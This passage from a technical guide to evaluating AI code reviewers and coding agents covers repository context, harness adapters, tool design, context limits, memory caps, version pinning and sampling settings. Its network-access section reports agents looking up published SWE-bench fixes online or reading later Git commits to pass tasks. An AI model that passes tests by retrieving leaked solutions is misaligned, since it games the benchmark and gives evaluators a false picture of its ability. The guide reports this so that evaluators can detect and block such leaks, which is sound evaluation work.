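- The added code is always the version from before the change. The model sees the old function next to a diff that alters it, and may comment on something that the author has just fixed.
- The specification allots 400 to 800 tokens to that code, yet package B is only about 200 tokens longer than A. If both figures are right, something else shrank to make room, and it may have been the diff.
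- The prompt asks for four to six issues per pull request. A comment about the added code can therefore take the place of one about the diff.

All three packages include at most four files of the diff, in about 1,200 tokens, but the median pull request in the dataset changes six files, so package A often contains less than the whole diff. Package C is supposed to resemble what a reviewer sees with the repository open, but the model can't open any files.

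A weaker objection is that newer models might handle the extra code better than GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which were already old when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Sonnet 4.6, which had the best score on package A, lost the most with the extra code, and GPT-4o-mini lost the least. The results are good evidence against these particular packages, but they provide little evidence about a reviewer that can read the current code for itself.

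### Choosing what to pack

*AACR-Bench* tested searching the repository for passages that resemble the change, a common way to choose which code the reviewer sees. Each model reviewed one block of changed lines at a time, with the change's title and description, and in some runs it also received the three most similar passages. The search either matched words, using BM25, or compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about.

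The BM25 rows in the benchmark's summary table appear to be in the wrong order. In the printed order, the F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls by 31% with BM25, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also lose recall, and Qwen3-Coder gains a lot. The benchmark also gives recall separately for diff-level, file-level and repository-level problems. The average of these figures, weighted by the number of problems of each kind, should equal the overall recall. It does for the runs without context, but for the BM25 runs it gives each model a figure that the summary table lists under a different model. The table below uses the recomputed values.

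| Model | No added code | BM25, recomputed | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% | 26.2% | 24.3% |

Retrieval barely changed the results, except that Qwen3-Coder lost about three points with embeddings. It also didn't help much with problems that need other files, where BM25 raised recall for only one of the five models. Text that is similar to the change is often irrelevant to it. In one published case, the change was to a Russian translation file, and the search returned a function for handling arrow keys and two import lines.

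Better selection of repository context can improve review comments. Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on 1,438 changes to Go code, adding the function around each change and similar code from other files in the same commit. They gave each comment to a second model that edits code, and counted a success if any comment led to exactly the revision that the human author made. This measure is stricter and narrower than recall. Success rose from 21.8% to 25.6% with the added code. Also adding definitions and uses of the changed names brought no further gain.

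The same added code raised success by 1.2 points instead of 3.8 when the prompt asked only for the single most important issue. A model limited to one comment can't report an additional problem it notices in the wider code without dropping another. An evaluator who tests added context under such a strict prompt may therefore wrongly conclude that the context is useless.

Extra code also made the model miss some issues it had found without that code. Sun and colleagues got their best result, 28.0%, by merging the comments from both runs. The merged set averaged 7.2 comments per change, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

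Context can also be a description of what the change is for. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of descriptions and surrounding code using their benchmark, ContextCRBench. They tested eight models, none released after January 2025, on 1,080 of its 67,910 entries. In the test closest to bug-finding, the model picks the line that a human reviewer commented on. The table gives the average share of first guesses that were right.

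| Context | Four closed models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Plus the bug report or feature request | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Plus the enclosing function, before and after the change | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Plus all of these and the pull request's description | 17.4% | 18.5% |

The request helped the closed models a little, and the enclosing function helped neither group. Hu and colleagues report a far larger effect on a different test, in which the model decides whether a change needs further review, but it is not much evidence that the added context helps models review code. Adding both the request and the pull request's description raised the closed models' average F1 from 36% to 64%. The test set contains equal numbers of merged and unmerged changes, so if those are the two classes, a model that always answers "yes" would get an F1 of 67%. Accuracy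 rose from 28%, which is worse than chance, to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

### Letting the model fetch its own context

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer benefit from giving the model access to the repository. They had people judge reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. They report these results in charts and give no numbers in the text, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

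The cause is also uncertain, because the reviewer gained repository access and the ability to run code at the same time. A reviewer that can run code may drop a false alarm after a quick test, which would improve precision even if the extra files didn't help. The harness or prompt may also have changed, since Trębacz and colleagues say elsewhere in the post that GPT-5 with repository access had "special scaffolding". Training a version of GPT-5 specifically for code review improved the results further, but that gain reflects the trained model and shouldn't count as a benefit of context.

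Results from CRBugBench hint that reading the repository matters more than running code. Its agents could do both, but they spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. However, Yang and colleagues did not test the agents without the repository, and a few well-chosen test runs could still account for a good share of the bugs caught.

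*AACR-Bench* appears to contradict OpenAI, but the fall in recall it reports could come entirely from stricter rules for reporting problems. When the models worked as agents in Claude Code with the repository available, recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 47.1% to 3.0% for GPT-5.2. *AACR-Bench* attributes this to "tunnel vision" that makes agents overlook obvious problems in the diff. But the agents also had the strict prompt that forbids reporting anything uncertain, and a second agent checked each suspected problem. The prompt for the other runs had no such rule and invited comments on maintainability and readability, which make up 626 of the 1,505 listed problems. The agent prompt excluded general concerns about code quality.

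Comparing the agents' results across types of problem is fairer, because the prompt was the same for every type. DeepSeek's agent found 4.3% of diff-level problems and 8.0% of repository-level ones, and Qwen's found 4.5% and 5.9%. Without tools, every model did better on diff-level problems than on repository-level ones. This pattern would be expected if repository access helps with bugs that need other files. The evidence is thin, however, because GLM's agent showed the opposite pattern, and the figures for Claude's agent imply an overall recall of about 14%, not the 10.1% in the summary table.

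The effect of using an agent also varied by programming language. Claude's F1 rose from 0.142 to 0.241 on Java and from 0.120 to 0.218 on Go, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.309 to 0.095 on C#. These comparisons draw on only 200 pull requests across ten languages, and the change of prompt also affects them. The differences are a good reason to check results by language, but they are weak evidence for choosing a setup for Java or C#.

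Access also doesn't guarantee that the model reads the right code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gave reviewers access to the full record of how a coding agent had produced a change, as well as the diff and the repository. Average recall rose from 23.0% to 25.9%, with gains in four of six configurations and small losses in the other two. The reviewers' tools returned only about 10% of the record's text, so the result mostly reflects which parts the models retrieved.

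*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measured how much of the necessary code agents open when repairing bugs. Developers marked the code that each of 1,136 tasks requires, and the harness logged what the agents opened. On a subset of 500 tasks, five agents running GPT-5 opened between 61% and 73% of the necessary files on average. They also often read relevant code but didn't use it in the fix. If review works similarly, a reviewer with access to the whole repository can miss a bug because it didn't open the relevant file, or because it opened the file but didn't notice the problem.

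### When context helps only one of the models

Context that helps one model find a bug may not help another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a bug that made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. The pull requests that introduced the bug had passed both human and automated review. When Anthropic later reran its review tool on them with the repositories needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

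Testing the extra repositories only on Opus 4.6 would have shown no benefit. Comparing the two models without them might also have shown no difference, if neither could find the bug from the diff, but this is a guess because Anthropic doesn't report a run of Opus 4.7 without the extra repositories. Anthropic also doesn't state how many times it ran each model, and the result for a single bug could easily change on a rerun. Still, the result led Anthropic to start adding support for extra repositories to its review tool.

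The case also shows that one repository may not be enough. The bug involved Claude Code's context handling, Anthropic's API and the model's extended thinking. A benchmark that checks out a single repository would omit part of that evidence, even if the model could search the whole repository.

### Measuring the effect by type of bug

"Diff only" needs a definition before anyone can measure what context adds to it. The baselines in these studies are quite different.

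| Source | What the baseline contains |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One block of changed lines |
| *AACR-Bench* | One block of changed lines, with the pull request's title and description |
| Kumar | Up to four files of the diff, basic details and a model-written summary |
| *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* | The whole diff and the repository |

For most purposes, a sensible baseline is the whole diff with the title and description, since a reviewer normally has all of these. An evaluator can then measure the effect of repository access against this baseline.

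1. Label each known bug before running any model. Record the least code that shows it to be a bug: the diff, the rest of a changed file, or other files in the repository. Go by where the evidence lies, even if the human comment is attached to a changed line. Bugs that need another repository or a running program should have their own label.
2. Prepare the repository as it stood at the time of the review, with the change applied. Delete later commits, as Yang and colleagues did, and restrict internet access, so that the model can't look up the fix.
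3. Run a diff-only arm and a repository-access arm with the same model, prompt, effort setting and filters. The second arm should add only tools for searching and reading. If code execution is also of interest, test it in a third arm.
4. Log which files and lines the model opens.
5. Report recall for each label in each arm, with the number of bugs and the total number of findings.

A prompt that asks for every finding, with a confidence rating, suits this test better than a strict one, for the reason seen in the Go study. If the harness puts code in the prompt instead of letting the model fetch it, the test should include another arm with the same amount of randomly chosen code, to separate the value of relevant code from the effect of a longer prompt. Sun and colleagues included such an arm, using random blocks from files in the same commit.

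Here is an invented result for 100 known bugs.

| Where the evidence lies | Known bugs | Found, diff only | Found, repository access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff | 50 | 30 (60%) | 28 (56%) |
| The rest of a changed file | 30 | 9 (30%) | 18 (60%) |
| Other files | 20 | 2 (10%) | 9 (45%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 55 (55%) |

Access raises overall recall by 14 points, but the gain depends on the benchmark's mix of bugs. On a benchmark made up only of bugs visible in the diff, the same reviewer would score 4 points lower with access. If a company's own bugs were 25% visible in the diff, 35% dependent on the rest of the file and 40% dependent on other files, recall would rise from about 30% to 53% at the benchmark's recall rates for each type. The company can calculate this from the table without a new run, provided that its bugs in each row are about as hard as the benchmark's.

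The log helps explain why the reviewer still misses some bugs. In the access arm, it missed 11 of the 20 bugs that depend on other files. If it never opened the necessary file for seven of those, better search tools or a higher turn limit might help it catch some of them. If it read the right code for the other four but reported nothing, showing it more of the repository is unlikely to help.

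## Choosing tools, limits and machines

Search tools and turn limits can keep a reviewer from opening the right file, and they matter even more for coding agents. An agent can write a correct fix and still fail because the fix never reaches the scorer or the agent's container runs out of memory. It can also pass by copying the published solution from the web. These runs count toward the pass rate like any others, so an evaluator has to find them in the logs.

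| Part of the setup | What can go wrong | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter to the benchmark | A correct fix reaches the scorer in an unusable form | Patches that are empty or won't apply |
| Tools | The harness can't read the model's tool calls, or a tool doesn't work | Runs with no valid actions; the same tool error on every call |
| Context shortening | The conversation outgrows the window, or the harness removes something the model needs | Overflow errors; a sudden drop in prompt length, then repeated reading of the same files |
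| Step and time limits | The harness stops the agent before it finishes | A step count equal to the cap; a timeout code |
| Output cap | A response ends in the middle of a thought | A response exactly as long as the cap; no edits to the repository |
| Memory | The system kills the container during an installation or a test | An out-of-memory error |
| Network and commit history | The agent looks up the fix, or a test hangs without a connection | Requests for the pull request or later commits; tests that time out for every model |
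| Software version | An update changes the prompt, the defaults or the model | Version numbers or request settings that differ between runs |

### The adapter

An adapter is the code that places a harness in the benchmark's environment and passes the harness's output to the scorer. SWE-bench's scorer reads only a patch, a text file that lists the edits in a fixed format, so the agent's closing message doesn't affect the score.

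*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent not designed for SWE-bench. Both used the model GLM 5.1 on the same 350 tasks. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out the patch as text in its final message, and the agent solved 67 tasks (19.1%). With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch from them, and the agent solved 257 tasks (73.4%).

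Most of the gap comes from formatting. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a handwritten patch unusable. 69.1% of the minimal adapter's patches would not apply to the repository, compared with under 1.5% of the full adapter's. Among patches that did apply, 62% of the minimal adapter's passed (67 of roughly 108), compared with about 75% of the full adapter's. Formatting may therefore not explain everything, although the patches that applied may also have come from easier tasks. The full adapter also had a more detailed prompt, and Zheng and colleagues don't attribute the gain to any single part of the adapter.

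The 19.1% figure is a very poor measure of GLM 5.1's coding ability. Adapters can also differ in less obvious ways, such as whether they export a patch when the agent times out or returns an error. The full adapter does, so an agent that has fixed the bug but not finished its checks can still pass. An adapter that waits for a final message would fail the same work.

A failed connection between a coding agent and a model can still return success codes. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tried to run Codex with a substitute model. Every request returned a success code, but Codex stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches. They left it out of their results, though an automated leaderboard might have given it a score of zero.

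### One shell tool or several typed tools

Some harnesses give the model only a shell, where it can run any command. Others add typed tools, which are separate functions for tasks such as reading, searching and editing files. An editing tool, for example, takes a file path, the old text and the new text.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, using a harness whose parts could be changed one at a time. Typed tools improved results for models that were weak at shell commands. Models that were good at shell commands worked effectively with the shell alone and cost much less to run that way, because they could combine several operations in one command. With the typed tools, the harness also blocked edits to files the model had not read and checked Python files for errors after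 each edit, which may account for some of the benefit.

The choice of tools may make little difference for a strong model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had rated hardest.

| Tools available | Tasks passed in each run, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| All | 36, 35, 35 |
| Shell, but no file-editing tools | 36, 37 |
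| File-editing tools, but no shell | 34 |

Without the shell, Opus 5 could not run tests, yet it passed only one or two fewer tasks. This suggests it could fix most of these bugs just by reading the code, but a single run of 45 tasks is too small to rule out a moderate drop in the pass rate.

A tool can also fail because of the environment. OpenCode, an open-source harness, downloads its search program the first time the model searches, but Liu and Han ran their agents offline, so the search tools didn't work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's pass rate on the 45 hard tasks was 11 points lower than with the program installed in advance. On a set of more than 400 tasks, the loss was only about two points, and another model, Qwen3.8-27B, did about two points better with the search tools broken. Models can often search through the shell instead, so the large drop on the hard tasks may be partly noise. Fixing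 the tool still makes sense, since users with an internet connection would have a working one.

### Models trained for one harness

Developers often fine-tune a model for coding by training it further on records of successful agent runs, which may all come from one harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models and their two base models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of the fine-tuned models, each to the right of its base model. Both were trained on runs in the OpenHands harness. The harness in the last row, mini-swe-agent, offers only a shell.

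| Harness | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 23.2% | 44.2% |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Other settings may account for part of that gap, because the OpenHands score was published earlier by others, while the mini-swe-agent score comes from a new run. But the model also scored about 26 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code, and both of those scores come from new runs.

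Training on one harness can't explain the whole drop, because the base model also lost 11 points. The training still raised the model's score by 6 points in mini-swe-agent, compared with over 24 points in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning because the base models' scores varied by fewer points between harnesses. But Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than the Nebius model's 59%. Weak models in general seem to struggle with a bare harness.

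The largest drop, SWE-Lego's fall to 8.4% in OpenCode, had a simpler cause. The model wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its runs contained no usable action. Two other fine-tuned models failed completely in Claude Code until Thangarajah and colleagues worked around a conflict over the permitted context length. Evaluators can catch such problems by reading a few transcripts before paying for a full run. All four fine-tuned models are small and open, so large commercial models may lose less.

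### Shortening the conversation

An agent's conversation grows with every file and test log it reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When the conversation no longer fits, the run ends unless the harness shortens the conversation.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness. The control version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The other began shortening old tool output once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the four newest outputs whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, keeping less text the older they were. The table gives the number of complete solutions by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

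| Context window, in tokens | Whole conversation | Old tool output shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks passed only with shortening and 5 passed only without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Three other open models also solved more tasks with shortening at that size. One of them, Devstral, went from 22 to 53.

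These results show that an agent that runs out of context fails tasks it could otherwise have solved, but not that shortening helps in ordinary use. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs filled it, and the advantage of shortening disappeared. A 20,480-token window is also very small by current standards. In one set of Liu and Han's runs, Claude Code's standing instructions and tool definitions alone took up about 16,600 tokens. The result is most relevant to people who run models on their own hardware with limited memory.

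Even where shortening helped most, it recovered only about half of the solutions lost with the small window, bringing the total to 72, compared with 102 in the largest window. Lewis tested the window sizes at different times, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row.

The gain may not come entirely from shortening. The second version also warned the model when it kept repeating a failed command and corrected some predictable command errors, and Lewis did not test these features separately. But Fan and colleagues kept their own check for repeated actions on throughout and varied only how the harness managed the conversation. They also found the largest benefit in the smallest context windows, mostly because fewer runs overflowed. So shortening probably accounts for much of Lewis's gain. Fan and colleagues also let the models retrieve text the harness had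 removed, but the models rarely did so and solved no more tasks.

Shortening also let the agent continue where the control version had stopped, so in the smallest window it took 6,517 turns instead of 3,280 and ran for 4.6 hours instead of 1.3. Shortening is meant to do this, but it means the two versions weren't compared at equal turns or running time.

### Limits on steps, time and output

The same step cap can allow different amounts of work in different harnesses. Zheng and colleagues found that harnesses define a turn differently, so they used running time as their main measure of resources. Liu and Han capped runs at 300 steps, but the cap covered only the main conversation, so a harness that passed work to a second agent could make further calls.

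The same time limit can also allow one harness fewer steps than another. On Liu and Han's own server, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other harnesses, so they doubled its time limit. With a model hosted by a vendor, speed also depends on how busy the service is. Anthropic has noticed that its pass rates change with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect, and it suggests spreading runs over several times of day and several days.

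An output cap limits the length of a single response, including the model's thinking. When a response reaches the cap, some harnesses prompt the model to continue, while others end the run, often before the model has edited anything. A cap that is high enough for one model may be too low for another that produces more thinking.

An evaluator can estimate how much a limit could affect a score by counting the failed runs that hit it. If a model passes 55 of 100 tasks and 20 of its failures hit the time limit, more time could raise its score to 75% at most. The real gain is usually much smaller, since agents tend to run out of time on tasks they were failing anyway. Rerunning those 20 tasks with a longer limit would give a better estimate, as long as the evaluator does the same for every model in the comparison.

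### Memory

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing-resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the processor and memory allowance that the benchmark specifies, and the most generous had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with the strictest setting.

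| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to about three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. The strict setting guaranteed each container its specified memory but killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Preventing those crashes barely changed the score, because most agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task.

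Beyond that point, extra resources also helped the agent solve tasks. Between three times the specification and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, more than 2 points of the gain would have come from something else. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run demanding tests. One task asks for a statistical model, and some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in functions and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects which model looks better, as well as how high the scores are.

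The threshold of three times the specification applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0. In Anthropic's test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises benchmark developers to publish a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, and to choose the two levels so that scores differ by no more than noise between them. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's approach to reset the time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output cap.

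### Network access and later commits

The official fix for a SWE-bench task is usually online. Agents in Liu and Han's early runs had web access, and they fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), compared with 4 of 445 Claude trials. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If the lookups caused the whole difference, they added about 18 points to the DeepSeek and Qwen pass rate and almost nothing to Claude's. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked access at the network level instead of relying on the prompt.

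An agent without web access can still find the answer if it is already in the container. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their containers still held commits made after the bug report, which an agent could read with an ordinary Git command. They tested nine models on 300 tasks before and after removing those commits. No model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7 fell the most, from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT 5.5 changed by about a point or less. On the full benchmark of 350 tasks, GPT 5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 1 point without the later commits, but Opus 4.7 would have led by about 5 with them in place. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the 8-point fall may be noise, but a leak like this can change a ranking.

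An evaluator who blocks network access will count some correct fixes as failures unless they take two precautions. Liu and Han had to drop the eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests call a public web service and hang without it. They also provided a local copy of the usual software packages so that agents could still install what they needed.

An evaluator can look for leaks in finished runs by checking the tool calls for GitHub searches, pull-request pages, downloaded patches and Git commands that show later commits.

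### Pinning versions

In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes: the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, a lower default effort setting, and a new line in the system prompt. The new line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final response. Someone who ran "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" on different days that spring would have tested several configurations under the same name.

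| Date of run | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | High | No | No |
| 20 March | Medium | No | No |
| 1 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 8 April | High | Yes | No |
| 12 April | High | No | No |
| 18 April | High | No | Yes |

The model available through Anthropic's API didn't change in any of these ways, so developers who called it directly from their own software were unaffected.

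Ordinary benchmark runs can miss such faults. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and few benchmark tasks include a pause that long. The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic detected their effect only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader range of tests. On one of those tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the limits in place.

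Most updates probably change the score less than that episode might suggest. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They found no significant improvement in the pass rate, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Similarly, Liu and Han found that Opus 5 passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in the current release. The older release cost less than half as much to run. Neither test was large enough to rule out a difference of a few points. Higher token use can lower a score if it makes more runs hit a limit.

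Pinning a version means installing an exact release and switching off automatic updates. This matters because some harnesses publish more than two releases a day and can update without asking the user. The harness version isn't the only thing to record:

- **The model.** While Liu and Han were working on their study, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and began serving V4.1-Flash under the same API name.
- **The settings sent with each request.** A saved request would have shown the change in default effort.
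- **The benchmark and its software.** Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks in version 2.0 that depended on outside software that had since changed, even though the containers themselves were pinned. After its maintainers fixed these and other faults in version 2.1, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%.

### A preflight check

A few cheap tests can catch many of these problems before a full run.

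1. **Submit the reference solution for every task.** It must pass. A script should make the official edits inside the container and let the adapter export them, because sending the official patch straight to the scorer would skip the adapter. This test catches missing packages, tests that need the network and tests that time out.
2. **Submit an empty solution for every task.** It must fail. If it passes, the tests may not detect the bug, the container may already contain the fix, or the scorer may be counting an error as a pass.
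3. **Try each tool inside the container.** Search for a word, edit a file and run a test. Then try to open the project's GitHub page and to list later commits, both of which should fail.
4. **Run each model on a few easy tasks and read the transcripts.** This shows whether the harness can read the model's tool calls.

On a review benchmark, the reference submission is the list of known bugs, written as findings. It should score 100% recall, and an empty review should score zero. If the harness filters out some findings, as Kodus's did with those it couldn't attach to a changed line, the list should go through the same filters.

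These checks won't reveal tests that reject other correct fixes, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

During the full run, the evaluator should record how every attempt ended. Here is an invented tally for two models on 200 tasks.

| How the run ended | Model A: runs | Model A: passed | Model B: runs | Model B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | 185 | 120 | 160 | 112 |
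| Context window full | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Step cap | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Time limit | 3 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Output cap | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Out of memory | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Server or network fault | 2 | not scored | 2 | not scored |

Model A passes 122 of 198 scored tasks (61.6%) and model B passes 116 (58.6%). But 17 of B's failures hit the time limit, compared with two of A's. B would move ahead if it passed seven of those 17 with more time and A gained none. Before saying that A is better at coding, the evaluator should rerun the tasks on which either model hit the limit, giving both models more time.

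The tally excludes server and network faults but counts runs that hit a limit, because a limit is part of the configuration and a model that works within it deserves credit. Liu and Han use the same rule. Memory failures are harder to classify, because either a badly set limit or the agent's own choices can make a container run out of memory. Excluding all memory failures would favour models that install heavy software, so the evaluator should decide how to treat them before seeing any scores.

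## Setting reasoning effort, temperature and the number of passes

Even when the prompt, tools and machine stay the same, the settings sent with each request can change how many bugs a reviewer finds. Reasoning effort affects how many files the model opens and how many suspected bugs it checks. Temperature affects which line of reasoning it follows, and an output cap can end a review before the model has reported anything. An evaluator can also run the same review several times and combine the findings, which more than doubled recall in one test.

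### How each setting reaches recall

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. The temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the pick. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model has just read a function that uses a list. It has a 75% chance of moving on to the next file and a 25% chance of starting a sentence about what happens if the list is empty, which would lead it to find a bug.

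| Temperature | Odds of moving on | Chance of following the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0 | Certain | 0% |

When the model is already more likely to follow the doubt, a low temperature has the opposite effect and makes it even more likely to do so. Average recall may therefore change little with temperature, even though a low temperature makes the set of bugs the reviewer finds more predictable.

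In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that the model receives the effort level as part of its input and is trained to be more or less thorough accordingly. At higher effort, it reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more hypotheses. In Hallie's illustration, the model uses about seven times as many tokens on the same prompt at the higher of two effort levels.

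Reading more files exposes the model to more bugs, and trying more hypotheses helps it recognise them. Extra checking can raise or lower recall, since the model may confirm a bug it was unsure about or reject a real one. A reviewer given only the diff and no tools can't open more files at any effort level, so the same change in effort may affect it less.

Hallie also describes a model that plans to test three explanations for a fault and drops the other two when the first proves right. That makes sense in debugging, where there is usually one fault to find, but in a review the other two explanations could point to separate bugs.

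Thinking mode lets a model reason before it answers. Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to reason. Recall rose from 9.4% to 20.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 17.3% to 20.9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, recall fell from 16.9% to 8.3%, which they attribute to badly formatted output. Because the ordinary and reasoning versions are separately trained models, these results are only a rough guide to the effect of switching thinking on or off in one model.

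Turning off thinking can also make tool calls fail. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never runs. A model reviewing code would then continue without the file it had tried to open. Anthropic says that for most tasks, thinking at low effort works better than no thinking and costs about the same.

Anthropic does not pass the output cap to the model, so the model can't adjust its output to fit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a small cap can end a response after the thinking and before any text. A scorer would count that as a review with no findings. If this happens on 10 of 100 typical pull requests, a reviewer with 60% recall will score 54%. Higher effort uses more of the cap, so raising effort without raising the cap can lower recall.

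A token cap carried over from an older model may also hold less text, because Claude's tokenizer changed with Opus 4.7 and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens. A cap of 16,000 may hold only as much text as about 11,900 tokens did before. Anthropic suggests starting with a cap of 64,000 for Opus 5 at the two highest effort levels. The API reports why each response ended, so an evaluator can count the reviews that hit the cap.

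Anthropic also offers a "task budget", an advisory limit on a whole agent run. The model receives a running countdown and adjusts its work to finish within the budget. If the budget is too small, the model may work less thoroughly, which could lower recall even when the logs show no truncated responses.

### Settings an evaluator can still control

Anthropic says that, from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, its API returns an error if an evaluator sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything other than the default. The last two settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Sonnet 4.5 still accepted a custom temperature, but not together with top_p.

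Thinking has become harder to control too. The table combines the migration guides with Anthropic's *Effort* and its general prompting guide.

| Model | Temperature | Thinking | Fixed budget of thinking tokens | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Adjustable | Off unless requested | Works, but deprecated | High |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Fixed | Off unless requested | Not available | High |
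| Opus 5 | Fixed | On; can be off at high effort or below | Not available | High |
| Opus 5.5 | Fixed | Always on | Not available | Medium |
| Fable 5.2 | Fixed | Always on | Not available | High |

Effort, the main control left, has five levels: low, medium, high, extra-high and max. Anthropic calls it a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model may skip thinking after a tool result even at max effort, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation grows. The number of thinking tokens, which the API reports, is therefore a better measure of how much reasoning went into a review than the effort level.

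The same effort level also doesn't guarantee the same amount of work on different models. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it recalibrated the levels again for Sonnet 5.5. Effort defaults to high on Opus 5 and to medium on Opus 5.5, so someone who upgrades without setting it changes both the model and the effort level.

Some evaluators try to control thinking through the prompt, but this can stop working after a model upgrade. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually keeps Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

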